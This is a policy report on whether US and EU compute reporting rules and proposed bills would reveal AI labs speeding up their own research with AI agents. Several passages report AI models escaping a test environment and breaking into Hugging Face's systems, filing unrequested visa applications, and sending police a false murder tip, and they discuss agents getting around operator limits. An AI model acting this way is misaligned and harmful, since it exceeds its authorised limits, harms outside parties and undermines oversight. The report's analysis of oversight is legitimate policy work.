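# Whether government compute reporting rules would reveal internal acceleration at an AI lab

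## What is acceleration inside an AI lab, and what could a compute report show of it?

Compute reporting rules require AI developers to tell a government, or the public, about their use of very large amounts of computing. President Biden introduced the first such rule by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws. Lawmakers mainly wanted to identify AI models that might be dangerous. The reports gained another possible use in 2026, when leading AI companies began to publish evidence that their own AI systems were doing much of their research work and speeding it up. A government that wanted to know how far this had gone might look first to the reports its laws already provide for.

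### Compute, and how to count it

The word "compute" covers both the capacity of computer chips and the amount of calculation they carry out. Engineers count the calculation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens a total in FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second, which is how chips are rated, would then be the car's speed. The 2023 order required a report at 10^26 FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second without a break, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. A hundred thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second would need about twelve days.

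A training run is the process in which a model learns from data. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long stage that gives a model its general knowledge, and leave out the trial runs before it and the refinements after it. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25, about half of GPT-4's total, and the threshold in the US order was about five times GPT-4's total.

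Inference means running a trained model to get output. A single answer takes far less compute than training the model, but a popular model gives so many answers that their total compute can exceed that of the training run. The lab's own staff are among the users. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000.

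Internal deployment is the use of a model only inside the company that built it. Most models are used this way for some time before release, and some are never released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that one of the two was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release. Internal use can be extensive. By OpenAI's count, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were working 3.1 eight-hour days in its research organisation for every day of human work.

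### Three ways for a lab to speed up

In this report, internal acceleration means that a lab's progress speeds up because its own AI systems are doing its research. AI systems can do research without speeding up a lab's progress, and progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a new training method is a likelier explanation than AI systems doing the research.

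The opposite case is a lab that uses AI systems heavily but whose models improve no faster than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, suggests how this could happen. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic added that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review of the code had become a new bottleneck. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole.

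AI systems that do research need chips, and so do the experiments they set up. How a lab finds this computing power greatly affects what an outsider could see.

One way a lab can accelerate is to buy or rent more chips and use them to run AI agents and the experiments those agents design. This form of acceleration leaves the most evidence for a government to find, in chip orders, electricity use and perhaps larger training runs. The evidence is also easy to misread, because more chips speed up research whether people or agents are doing it. For example, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 and rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown significantly.

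A lab can also move compute from customers to research without changing its total, by running research agents on chips that had served the public. OpenAI has described a similar shift, though between two kinds of research. In August 2026, new security restrictions on its Astra models took effect, and within a week the chips allotted to those models fell by 59%. Teams used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The total across the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed, so a report of that total alone would not have shown the shift.

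Finally, a lab can get more progress from the same compute. Its agents may find training methods that need fewer FLOP, or choose better experiments so that less compute is wasted on bad ones. Gains of this type need not increase any compute total. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 the average result was about 3 times the starting speed, and by April 2026 it was about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading this as the speed-up of a real training run, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

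They may also matter most for what comes later. Tom Davidson, who writes about feedback loops in AI research, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which in turn produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that the key question is whether this loop can speed up over time with compute held fixed. He thinks recent evidence rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments cancels the benefit of extra labour from the start, though the shortage could still do so later.

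### Why governments are asking

OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation on its own. Some of the people in charge are uneasy about this, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hopes for a slowdown, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

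On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that automated research might advance AI capabilities faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

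The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording was far too soft for the danger, in comments Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. For compute reporting, the wording matters less than the need to measure the pace of AI development before anyone can control it.

Outsiders are badly placed to detect acceleration inside an AI lab. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The participants disagreed about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but broadly agreed that one is possible. It could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it.

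Evidence conflicted on whether automation had sped up AI progress by the summer of 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of measurements in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had begun a new and higher trend in capability, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. Fist and colleagues concluded that there was still limited evidence that partial automation was accelerating capabilities in general. They added that even full automation might only keep the existing trend going, because of compute shortages or diminishing returns to research.

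Later evidence favours a real acceleration, at least at one company. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic with unusually close access and published its findings in November. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase was probably due to AI doing AI research. This is the best outside estimate so far, but readers cannot check how METR reached it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

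### Why regulators chose training compute

For all of these laws, regulators needed a simple way to decide which models deserved attention, not a measure of research speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains why training compute suited that purpose. Training compute rises with capability because, under scaling laws, a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute, data and size grow. A developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold will therefore usually end up with a weaker model. Compute is also a single number that means the same thing on different hardware. Developers know it in advance because they have to plan large runs and reserve the chips, and outsiders can in principle verify it afterwards, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Finally, it costs so much that a high threshold covers rich companies while sparing universities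 and small firms.

An alternative to measuring compute is to test what a model can do. Tests measure the danger more directly, but a developer can run them only once the model exists, different testers may reach different results, and no test can easily prove that a model lacks an ability. The article therefore recommends using compute as a first filter, followed by tests and other scrutiny.

The article also lists weaknesses of the compute threshold. Developers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and some may count it creatively. Refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and in some cases as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Better algorithms also make models below the threshold more capable over time. The article cites research in which these algorithms had the same effect as doubling training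 compute every nine months.

A more basic problem is that a threshold sorts models by how much compute was used to train them, while acceleration is an increase in the speed of research. Suppose a lab trains two models a year apart, each with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In between, human researchers might have made modest improvements, or thousands of agents might have reworked the training method and made the second model far more capable. The lab would report the same two totals either way. A government could tell the two cases apart only if the rule also required other information, such as test results or an account of who did the research.

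### Five tests for a reporting rule

How much a reporting rule reveals depends on what triggers a report and what the report must contain. If only a single large training run triggers one, a lab can use enormous amounts of compute on agents and small experiments without having to report it. A total in FLOP does not show how a lab divides its chips between customers and research, or how much of the research its AI systems do.

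The third test is timing, and a recent change at OpenAI shows why it is hard to pass. Before June 2026, the company's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for about three times as many hours as the researchers worked. A change like that might not appear in a yearly report for most of a year.

The fourth question is who reads the report. It may go to the public, or in confidence to an agency, which needs staff who understand it. Fist and colleagues generally favour public disclosure, with some sensitive information going only to the government, but they think the US government lacks the institutions to keep up fully with signs of automated research.

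The last test is whether anyone can check what the lab reports. Chip-hours on a cloud company's bill offer some check on compute. Claims about how much faster research is going are harder to check, partly because most of the evidence is inside the company. The abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A lab may be able to hide its compute, too. Anthropic, writing about how countries might verify a pause in AI development, said that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

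## What has the US federal government required labs to report?

As far as the public record shows, the US government has collected compute reports from AI developers only once, through a survey that the Department of Commerce sent out on 26 January 2024. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring such reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. The government has since turned to testing models before release and collecting reports of accidents, while members of Congress have introduced bills that touch on how labs use their models in-house. Officials could have used the abandoned reporting scheme to learn much more than the size of a lab's training runs.

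### The order and the survey

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set two reporting requirements, which the Commerce Department restated in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). First, companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" had to keep the government informed about their work. The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to become so. Second, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

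Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to say who held each model's weights (the parameters, which are enough to run a copy) and how those weights were guarded. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which staff or outsiders try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities.

Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. The Act gives the government strong powers to gather information, including inspecting a company's books and premises and taking sworn testimony. It also shaped the reasons Commerce gave for the rule. The department wanted to know how many companies could build such models, whether military suppliers could rely on them, and whether adversaries could steal or misuse them. Commerce's Bureau of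 Industry and Security announced the proposal in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). In the announcement, the Bureau's head spoke of understanding the "capabilities and security" of advanced systems. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that AI was progressing rapidly and that the rule would help the government keep pace. None of the officials quoted mentioned AI systems speeding up AI research.

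The Bureau sent the 2024 survey, which was mandatory, to companies it had identified as building or planning to build these models. It later called the survey a pilot. The results do not appear to be public, probably because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The closest thing to a published result is the Bureau's estimate, eight months after the survey, that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range leaves open whether the rule applied to any company, though the Bureau may have known more than it could publish.

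### How the quarterly reports would have worked

The proposed rule would have required a company to email the Bureau each quarter if it was doing either of two things or planned to within six months.

One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes refinements after pre-training. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. The Bureau counted this as two operations, which settled one of the questions that make compute totals hard to compare. A company that counted it as one would have halved its total.

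The definition leaves unclear whether compute from different stages of training should be added together. Suppose a lab spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training a model and 5 × 10^25 on refining it. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 is reportable if the two stages count as one run, but neither stage is reportable if they count as separate runs. A lab wanting to stay below the threshold would have had a reason to count them separately.

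The other trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that met two conditions. Its theoretical top speed had to be above 10^20 operations per second, and the network linking its machines had to be faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would exactly equal the speed threshold.

A cluster just large enough to be reported could complete a reportable training run in about 29 days. Chips spend much of a real run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that the cluster achieves 40% of its top speed, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, it would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds. A company with one such cluster could finish three reportable runs in a quarter. The government would therefore have learned from the cluster reports which companies could train a model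 above the threshold, often before they had announced any plan to do so.

Notices would have been due in the middle of January, April, July and October, and each would have listed everything reportable that the company planned to do in the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. If the Bureau asked for clarification, the company would have had a week to reply. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. The Bureau expected the work to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

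### What the government would have learned

Officials would have learned little about acceleration from the quarterly notice. A leading lab that trains large models all year would have sent much the same notice every quarter. Shorter gaps between its large runs might have been a sign that its research was speeding up, but the lab might equally have bought more chips.

A hypothetical lab with ten times the threshold capacity can perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a quarter at 40% use. In spring it uses half of them to serve customers, a quarter for one large training run, and a quarter for AI agents and their experiments, none of which is large enough to report. In summer it moves half of the customers' share to the agents, which doubles the compute available for automated research. The notice for each quarter would list one run of about 8 × 10^26 operations and no new cluster.

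Cluster reports would have been more useful for tracking growth. If a lab had tripled its capacity in a year, the government would have known and could have asked what the new chips were for. The reports would not have shown how the lab used the chips it already had, and they might have missed some capacity. A single large training run needs fast links between its chips, but agents can work in many separate places, so a lab could run them on several smaller clusters that each fell below the threshold. If a lab rented its chips, the cloud company that owned them would have filed the report. A separate proposed rule on foreign users of American clouds dealt with identifying the customer.

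The Bureau's follow-up questions could have revealed far more. According to the Federal Register text, they had to address the subjects in the order but "may not be limited to" them. Those subjects included any activity related to "training, developing, or producing" the models, and any activity or risk that raised national security concerns. Either is broad enough to cover AI systems that design and test their successors. Officials could have asked what share of a lab's chips ran research agents, which unreleased model the agents used, and how long a typical project took compared with a year earlier.

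This makes the compute trigger look more useful than the notice alone would suggest. The trigger was a poor measure of research speed, but it would have required every leading lab to answer the Bureau's questions. Because the Bureau could ask something new each time, it could still learn more from labs that were always above the threshold.

Acceleration could still have escaped notice. Someone at the Bureau had to think to ask about it, and little in the published reasons for the rule would have prompted them to. The Bureau's list of dangers for red-team testing included a model copying itself, but not a model doing AI research. Questions also followed only after a lab gave notice of a large training run or cluster, so a lab that had found a way to make progress through small experiments alone could have replied that it had nothing to report. The government would at least have seen that a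 leading lab had stopped training large models, which would have been strange enough to investigate.

Quarterly answers were more timely than a yearly report, but a change that began just after one set of answers could still have gone unreported for about three months. The jump in agents' working hours at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 took slightly less than three months.

The reliability of the answers is harder to judge. The proposed rule relied on companies to describe themselves accurately, but the law behind it would have let officials inspect records and question people under oath. The public would have learned nothing directly from the quarterly answers, because the confidentiality rule that covered the survey would have applied to them too.

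### The argument over compute triggers

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), supported collecting data on the AI industry but objected to using compute to decide who had to report. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, it argued that a model trained with a great deal of compute might be harmless, while a better-designed model trained with less might be dangerous and escape the rule. It wanted thresholds based on what models could do, which officials would revise as abilities and risks changed. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had already drafted guidelines that judged models by their capabilities.

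The centre also worried about open-source projects, where many people contribute to a model and it may be unclear who owns or possesses it. Requiring this information might discourage volunteers from contributing.

Biden's order required Commerce to update the thresholds, and the Bureau expected to do so as the technology advanced, but this answers only part of the objection. The Bureau wrote that updates might limit the number of additional companies the rule covered, which suggests that it expected to raise the thresholds as large runs became common. If better algorithms let a lab build an equally capable model with less compute, officials would instead need to lower the threshold to keep that model covered.

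The dispute over thresholds matters less for acceleration than for the dangers the Bureau had in mind. A capability threshold would have had the advantage of covering a small model that was unusually good at research. But the leading labs would have been above either kind of threshold, and neither kind would have measured how fast they were progressing. Whether the Bureau learned that depended on what it asked the labs that had to report.

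### What Washington sees now

In June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks AI companies to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The assessments are voluntary and focus on the models best at hacking. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls it a de facto licensing system. He noted in October that the administration had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models were covered.

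Officials who test a series of models this way could see whether each one is better at AI research than the last, and whether the gaps between them are shrinking. They would not learn how much of the lab's research AI systems had done. They would also see a model only when its developer was preparing to release it, so they would not have seen the research prototype that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not intend to release.

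A second order followed in late September, along with an agreement between the White House and the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials were using firmer language within two weeks.

On 9 October, Anthropic confirmed that its models had taken several unintended actions during tests. One had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and another had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi,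 Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement, which includes the sentence "This notification and remediation process is not optional." The task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. Gold (2026) noted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this was the task force's first action.

The task force then assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report incidents, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. By mid-October the group had started work with a 120-day deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an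 agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

Unlike release testing, this definition covers models used only inside a lab. If a research agent on an internal project got around its restrictions, the company would have an incident to report even if it had never released the model. But an agent that does exactly what its operators ask can speed up research enormously without causing an incident. A rise in the number of reports would also be poor evidence of acceleration, because agents might be doing more work or behaving worse, or the company might have become better at detecting incidents.

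The records behind the reports might be more useful than the reports themselves. The agencies advise companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and to reconstruct what their agents did. An official with access to such logs could count the hours agents worked and see what they worked on. But the agencies do not ask for such a count, and their guidance is voluntary.

Anthropic's own disclosures show that information about an incident can take months to reach the authorities even when a company comes forward. Its model sent the false tip in July. Hoefer notes that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The earliest of the visa applications dated from May. A government that relies on companies to report their own incidents cannot learn of them before the companies do.

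### The bills before Congress

One bill would make automated AI research itself reportable. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. The Commerce Department would use "capability or other thresholds" to decide which models posed significant risks, and their developers would have seven days to report certain events and discoveries. These include evidence that a model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research and development, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the consequences could be serious for national security or public safety. A press release on the bill from Capitol Releases describes AI systems as increasingly capable of "accelerating their own development" and argues that the country has lacked a formal way to learn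 when something goes wrong.

Of the federal measures so far, this bill comes closest to what a government would need. It applies regardless of the size of the training run, and whether or not the model is on sale. But the word "unprompted", read literally, would exclude the way a lab normally speeds up its research, which is by telling agents what to work on. Moran may have meant only to exclude tests designed to bring out the behaviour, but the press release's example, a model that can "autonomously improve itself", fits the literal reading. Commerce could fix this by regulation, because the bill lets it add other capabilities to the list.

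The bill also treats acceleration as a one-time discovery. The company would report that a model could speed up research and when it found this out, then add further information about the event as it emerged. Officials would not receive regular figures showing how much faster the research had become.

In other respects the bill is well designed to get honest answers. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report could help people sue or prosecute the company as much as it helps prevent the next accident. Moran's bill would exempt reports from public disclosure and bar their use as evidence against the company that filed them. It would also bar governments from using the information to regulate that company, except to deal with risks to national security or public safety or to enforce the reporting duty itself. Commerce could inspect records, issue subpoenas and fine a company up to $2 million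 for each day of a continuing violation. The bill has made little visible progress; LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, with Moran as its only sponsor.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a larger and more prominent proposal, keeps the old compute threshold and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July with support from both parties. The bill counts refinements and other substantial modifications towards the total, which removes the 2024 proposal's ambiguity about separate stages. Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they decide whether to release a model and, separately, whether to use it internally. An outside auditor would check each year that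 each developer was following its framework.

The framework would describe how a lab decides to use a new model in its own research, but not when the lab had done so or how much research the model was doing. The bill is concerned with models that might contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A model would not meet that description just because it doubled the pace of a lab's research.

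The bill would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill's leading Democratic sponsor. According to the summary, the bill's transparency and reporting section also covers internal use. A verifier with that access could probably tell whether AI systems were speeding up the lab's research. But its task would be to judge whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks, so it might have no reason to measure the speed-up or tell the government about it. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, Commerce could suspend or limit even the internal use of a model, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

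The bill could leave out labs that keep their models to themselves, because a company counts as a large developer only if, over three years, it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. A lab that spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would not have to publish a framework. The bill would also let Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Commerce would have to consider improvements in algorithms when reviewing the threshold, but it could not extend the rules to a dangerous model that, because of those improvements, needed less than 10^26 operations.

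The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, had been pressing for a committee vote that month and wanted to add requirements for containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. None of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

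Two Democratic and two Republican senators announced a transparency bill on 24 September. It would have the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In August, Fist and colleagues had urged Congress to go further and require companies to be transparent specifically about how they manage the risks of automated research. Any of these bills that has not become law by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

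## What must labs tell the EU, and does that cover models they keep in-house?

The European Union, unlike the US federal government, has a compute reporting rule in force. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of any general-purpose model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Labs normally send this short notice once per model. Labs that have signed a voluntary Code of Practice also give the Commission a longer report on each model, including whether they use it to build other models. It is unsettled whether these duties cover a model that a lab never sells.

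### The notice

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and which could therefore do harm on a large scale. The law uses training compute as a proxy for those abilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into the class unless its developer can show that it does not belong. The Commission can add other models by its own decision, and can raise or lower the threshold as algorithms and chips improve. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would not allow its threshold to be lowered.

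The threshold is low for a leading lab. A cluster just large enough to be reportable under the 2024 US proposal would reach the threshold in about three days.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), labs should estimate total training compute before pre-training begins and notify the Commission then if the estimate crosses the threshold. Although the guidelines do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

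The notice must include an estimate of the training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the company reached it. One accepted method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The estimate may be off by 30% either way, so a reported 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP could mean anything from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^26. The compute two models needed could therefore differ by that much without the difference showing up reliably in the notices.

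The notice does not cover who or what did the research. A lab that disputes its model's classification must also argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's design and training techniques as well as its test results. The leading labs have no reason to make that argument, because their models plainly belong in the class.

### What counts as training compute

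The general rule in the guidelines is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Pre-training and later refinements go into one total, which avoids the ambiguity in the US proposal about separate stages. The total also includes the compute a lab uses to generate private training data, even data it discards. If a model writes 100 examples and the lab keeps the best ten, the lab counts the compute for all 100.

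A lab need not count several large uses of compute: testing the finished model, training auxiliary models such as those that score answers during training, and training a "parent" model whose abilities a smaller model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. If a lab trained an enormous model for its own use and sold only a smaller one distilled from it, the notice for the smaller model would omit the compute used to train the larger one. Whether the larger model needed its own notice would depend on how the dispute over in-house models is resolved.

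The exclusion that matters most for acceleration covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in generating data. A lab could run thousands of experiments to find a better training method, but would report only the compute for the final run that used it.

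The words "by humans" may prove important, because when an AI agent runs the experiments, draws the conclusions and rewrites the training code, no human need have learnt anything. Read literally, the exclusion would then not apply, and the general rule might require the lab to count the experiments. If it did, reported totals would grow as agents took over the research. The Commission probably did not intend this, since its examples distinguish experiments from training, not human researchers from AI ones, and labs have little reason to adopt the stricter reading voluntarily. But the guidelines allow the list to change as technology evolves, so the Commission could adopt that reading without amending the Act. Even then, a single total would not show how much compute went to agents' experiments.

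### When a changed model counts as new

The Commission treats a model's large pre-training run and all later development by the same company as part of one model's life, however much the model changes. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that means more than 10^26 FLOP. The original developer could use several times that much compute on refinements without having a new model to report.

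The guidelines require a company to notify the Commission again if the Commission accepted its argument that its model is not dangerous enough for the class, and the facts behind that decision later change substantially. A lab whose first estimate fell below the threshold must also keep tracking the model's total compute and report if it later crosses the threshold. Labs do not otherwise have to report again. They must keep their technical documentation up to date, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees it only on request.

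A lab that starts several large pre-training runs a year would thus report a series of dates and compute totals to the EU. Shorter gaps between runs might mean faster research or just more chips, the same ambiguity as in the quarterly notices the United States proposed. But the series would stop if the lab switched to repeatedly refining one base model, even if agents were making each round of refinement better and quicker than the last.

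### Models that a lab never sells

The Act treats models differently from systems, which combine a model with other parts, such as a user interface or access to tools. Article 2 applies the Act to companies "placing on the market" either one, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. It also applies the Act to companies "putting into service" a system, which includes supplying one "for own use in the Union". The wording of the articles can therefore cover an in-house system, but it includes no matching phrase for an in-house model, and the duty to report compute concerns models.

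*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets the Act as regulating only models that companies place on the EU market. It adds that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The case for a wider reading starts from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* reproduces the full text. Under the recital, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The duties do not apply if the developer uses the model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk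 "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital also repeats that models used only for research and development before marketing fall outside the definition.

The European Commission has read the sentence about systemic risk as overriding the exception for internal processes. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, limits the exception to models without systemic risk. The 2025 guidelines are less clear. They list internal use as an example of placing on the market, but only where the process is essential to a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU. Research agents arguably meet the first condition, since a lab that relied on them could not produce its next model without them, though it could keep selling its current one.

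The fullest legal analysis is *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Pistillo argues that a model can do little research until a lab gives it tools, access to code and chips to run experiments on, and that adding these makes the model part of a system. He reads Recital 97 as treating the model as on the market once the lab starts using that system. Under the opposite reading, he argues, the Act would perversely cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most powerful ones.

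The weak point of this argument is that it depends on a recital. Pistillo cites a Court of Justice ruling that a recital can help interpret a rule. But he rejects a broad reading of another recital, on scientific research, because a recital cannot override an article. A lab's lawyers could use the same principle against him by arguing that Recital 97 expands the meaning of "placing on the market" rather than explaining it.

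A lab could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company has built and begun to use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this mostly does not cover automated AI research, because science must be the only purpose and another recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither term, so he borrows from the EU's law on chemicals. There, scientific research means controlled experiments on less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up or improving a production process. By analogy, building a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while using agents to improve the next commercial model would be closer to product-oriented research.

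The analogy is sensible, but courts don't have to adopt it. EU privacy law interprets scientific research more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, concedes that the Commission might extend the exemption to very large research projects comparable to the Large Hadron Collider. Pistillo also leaves open what happens when a lab puts a general-purpose model into a system it has built purely for research. Still, the exemption looks hard to use for a model that helps both a company's researchers and its product engineers.

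Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, largely accept this route into the Act. They conclude that it would cover most of the general-purpose models that labs use internally, and that speeding up commercial model development should not count as exempt science, though they note that key boundaries remain untested. Unlike Pistillo, they doubt that the Commission would learn much as a result. The Code of Practice ties its detailed reports to placing a model on the market, so for a model that stays in-house, they expect officials to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures. This seems inconsistent with their first conclusion, because if using a model in-house counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

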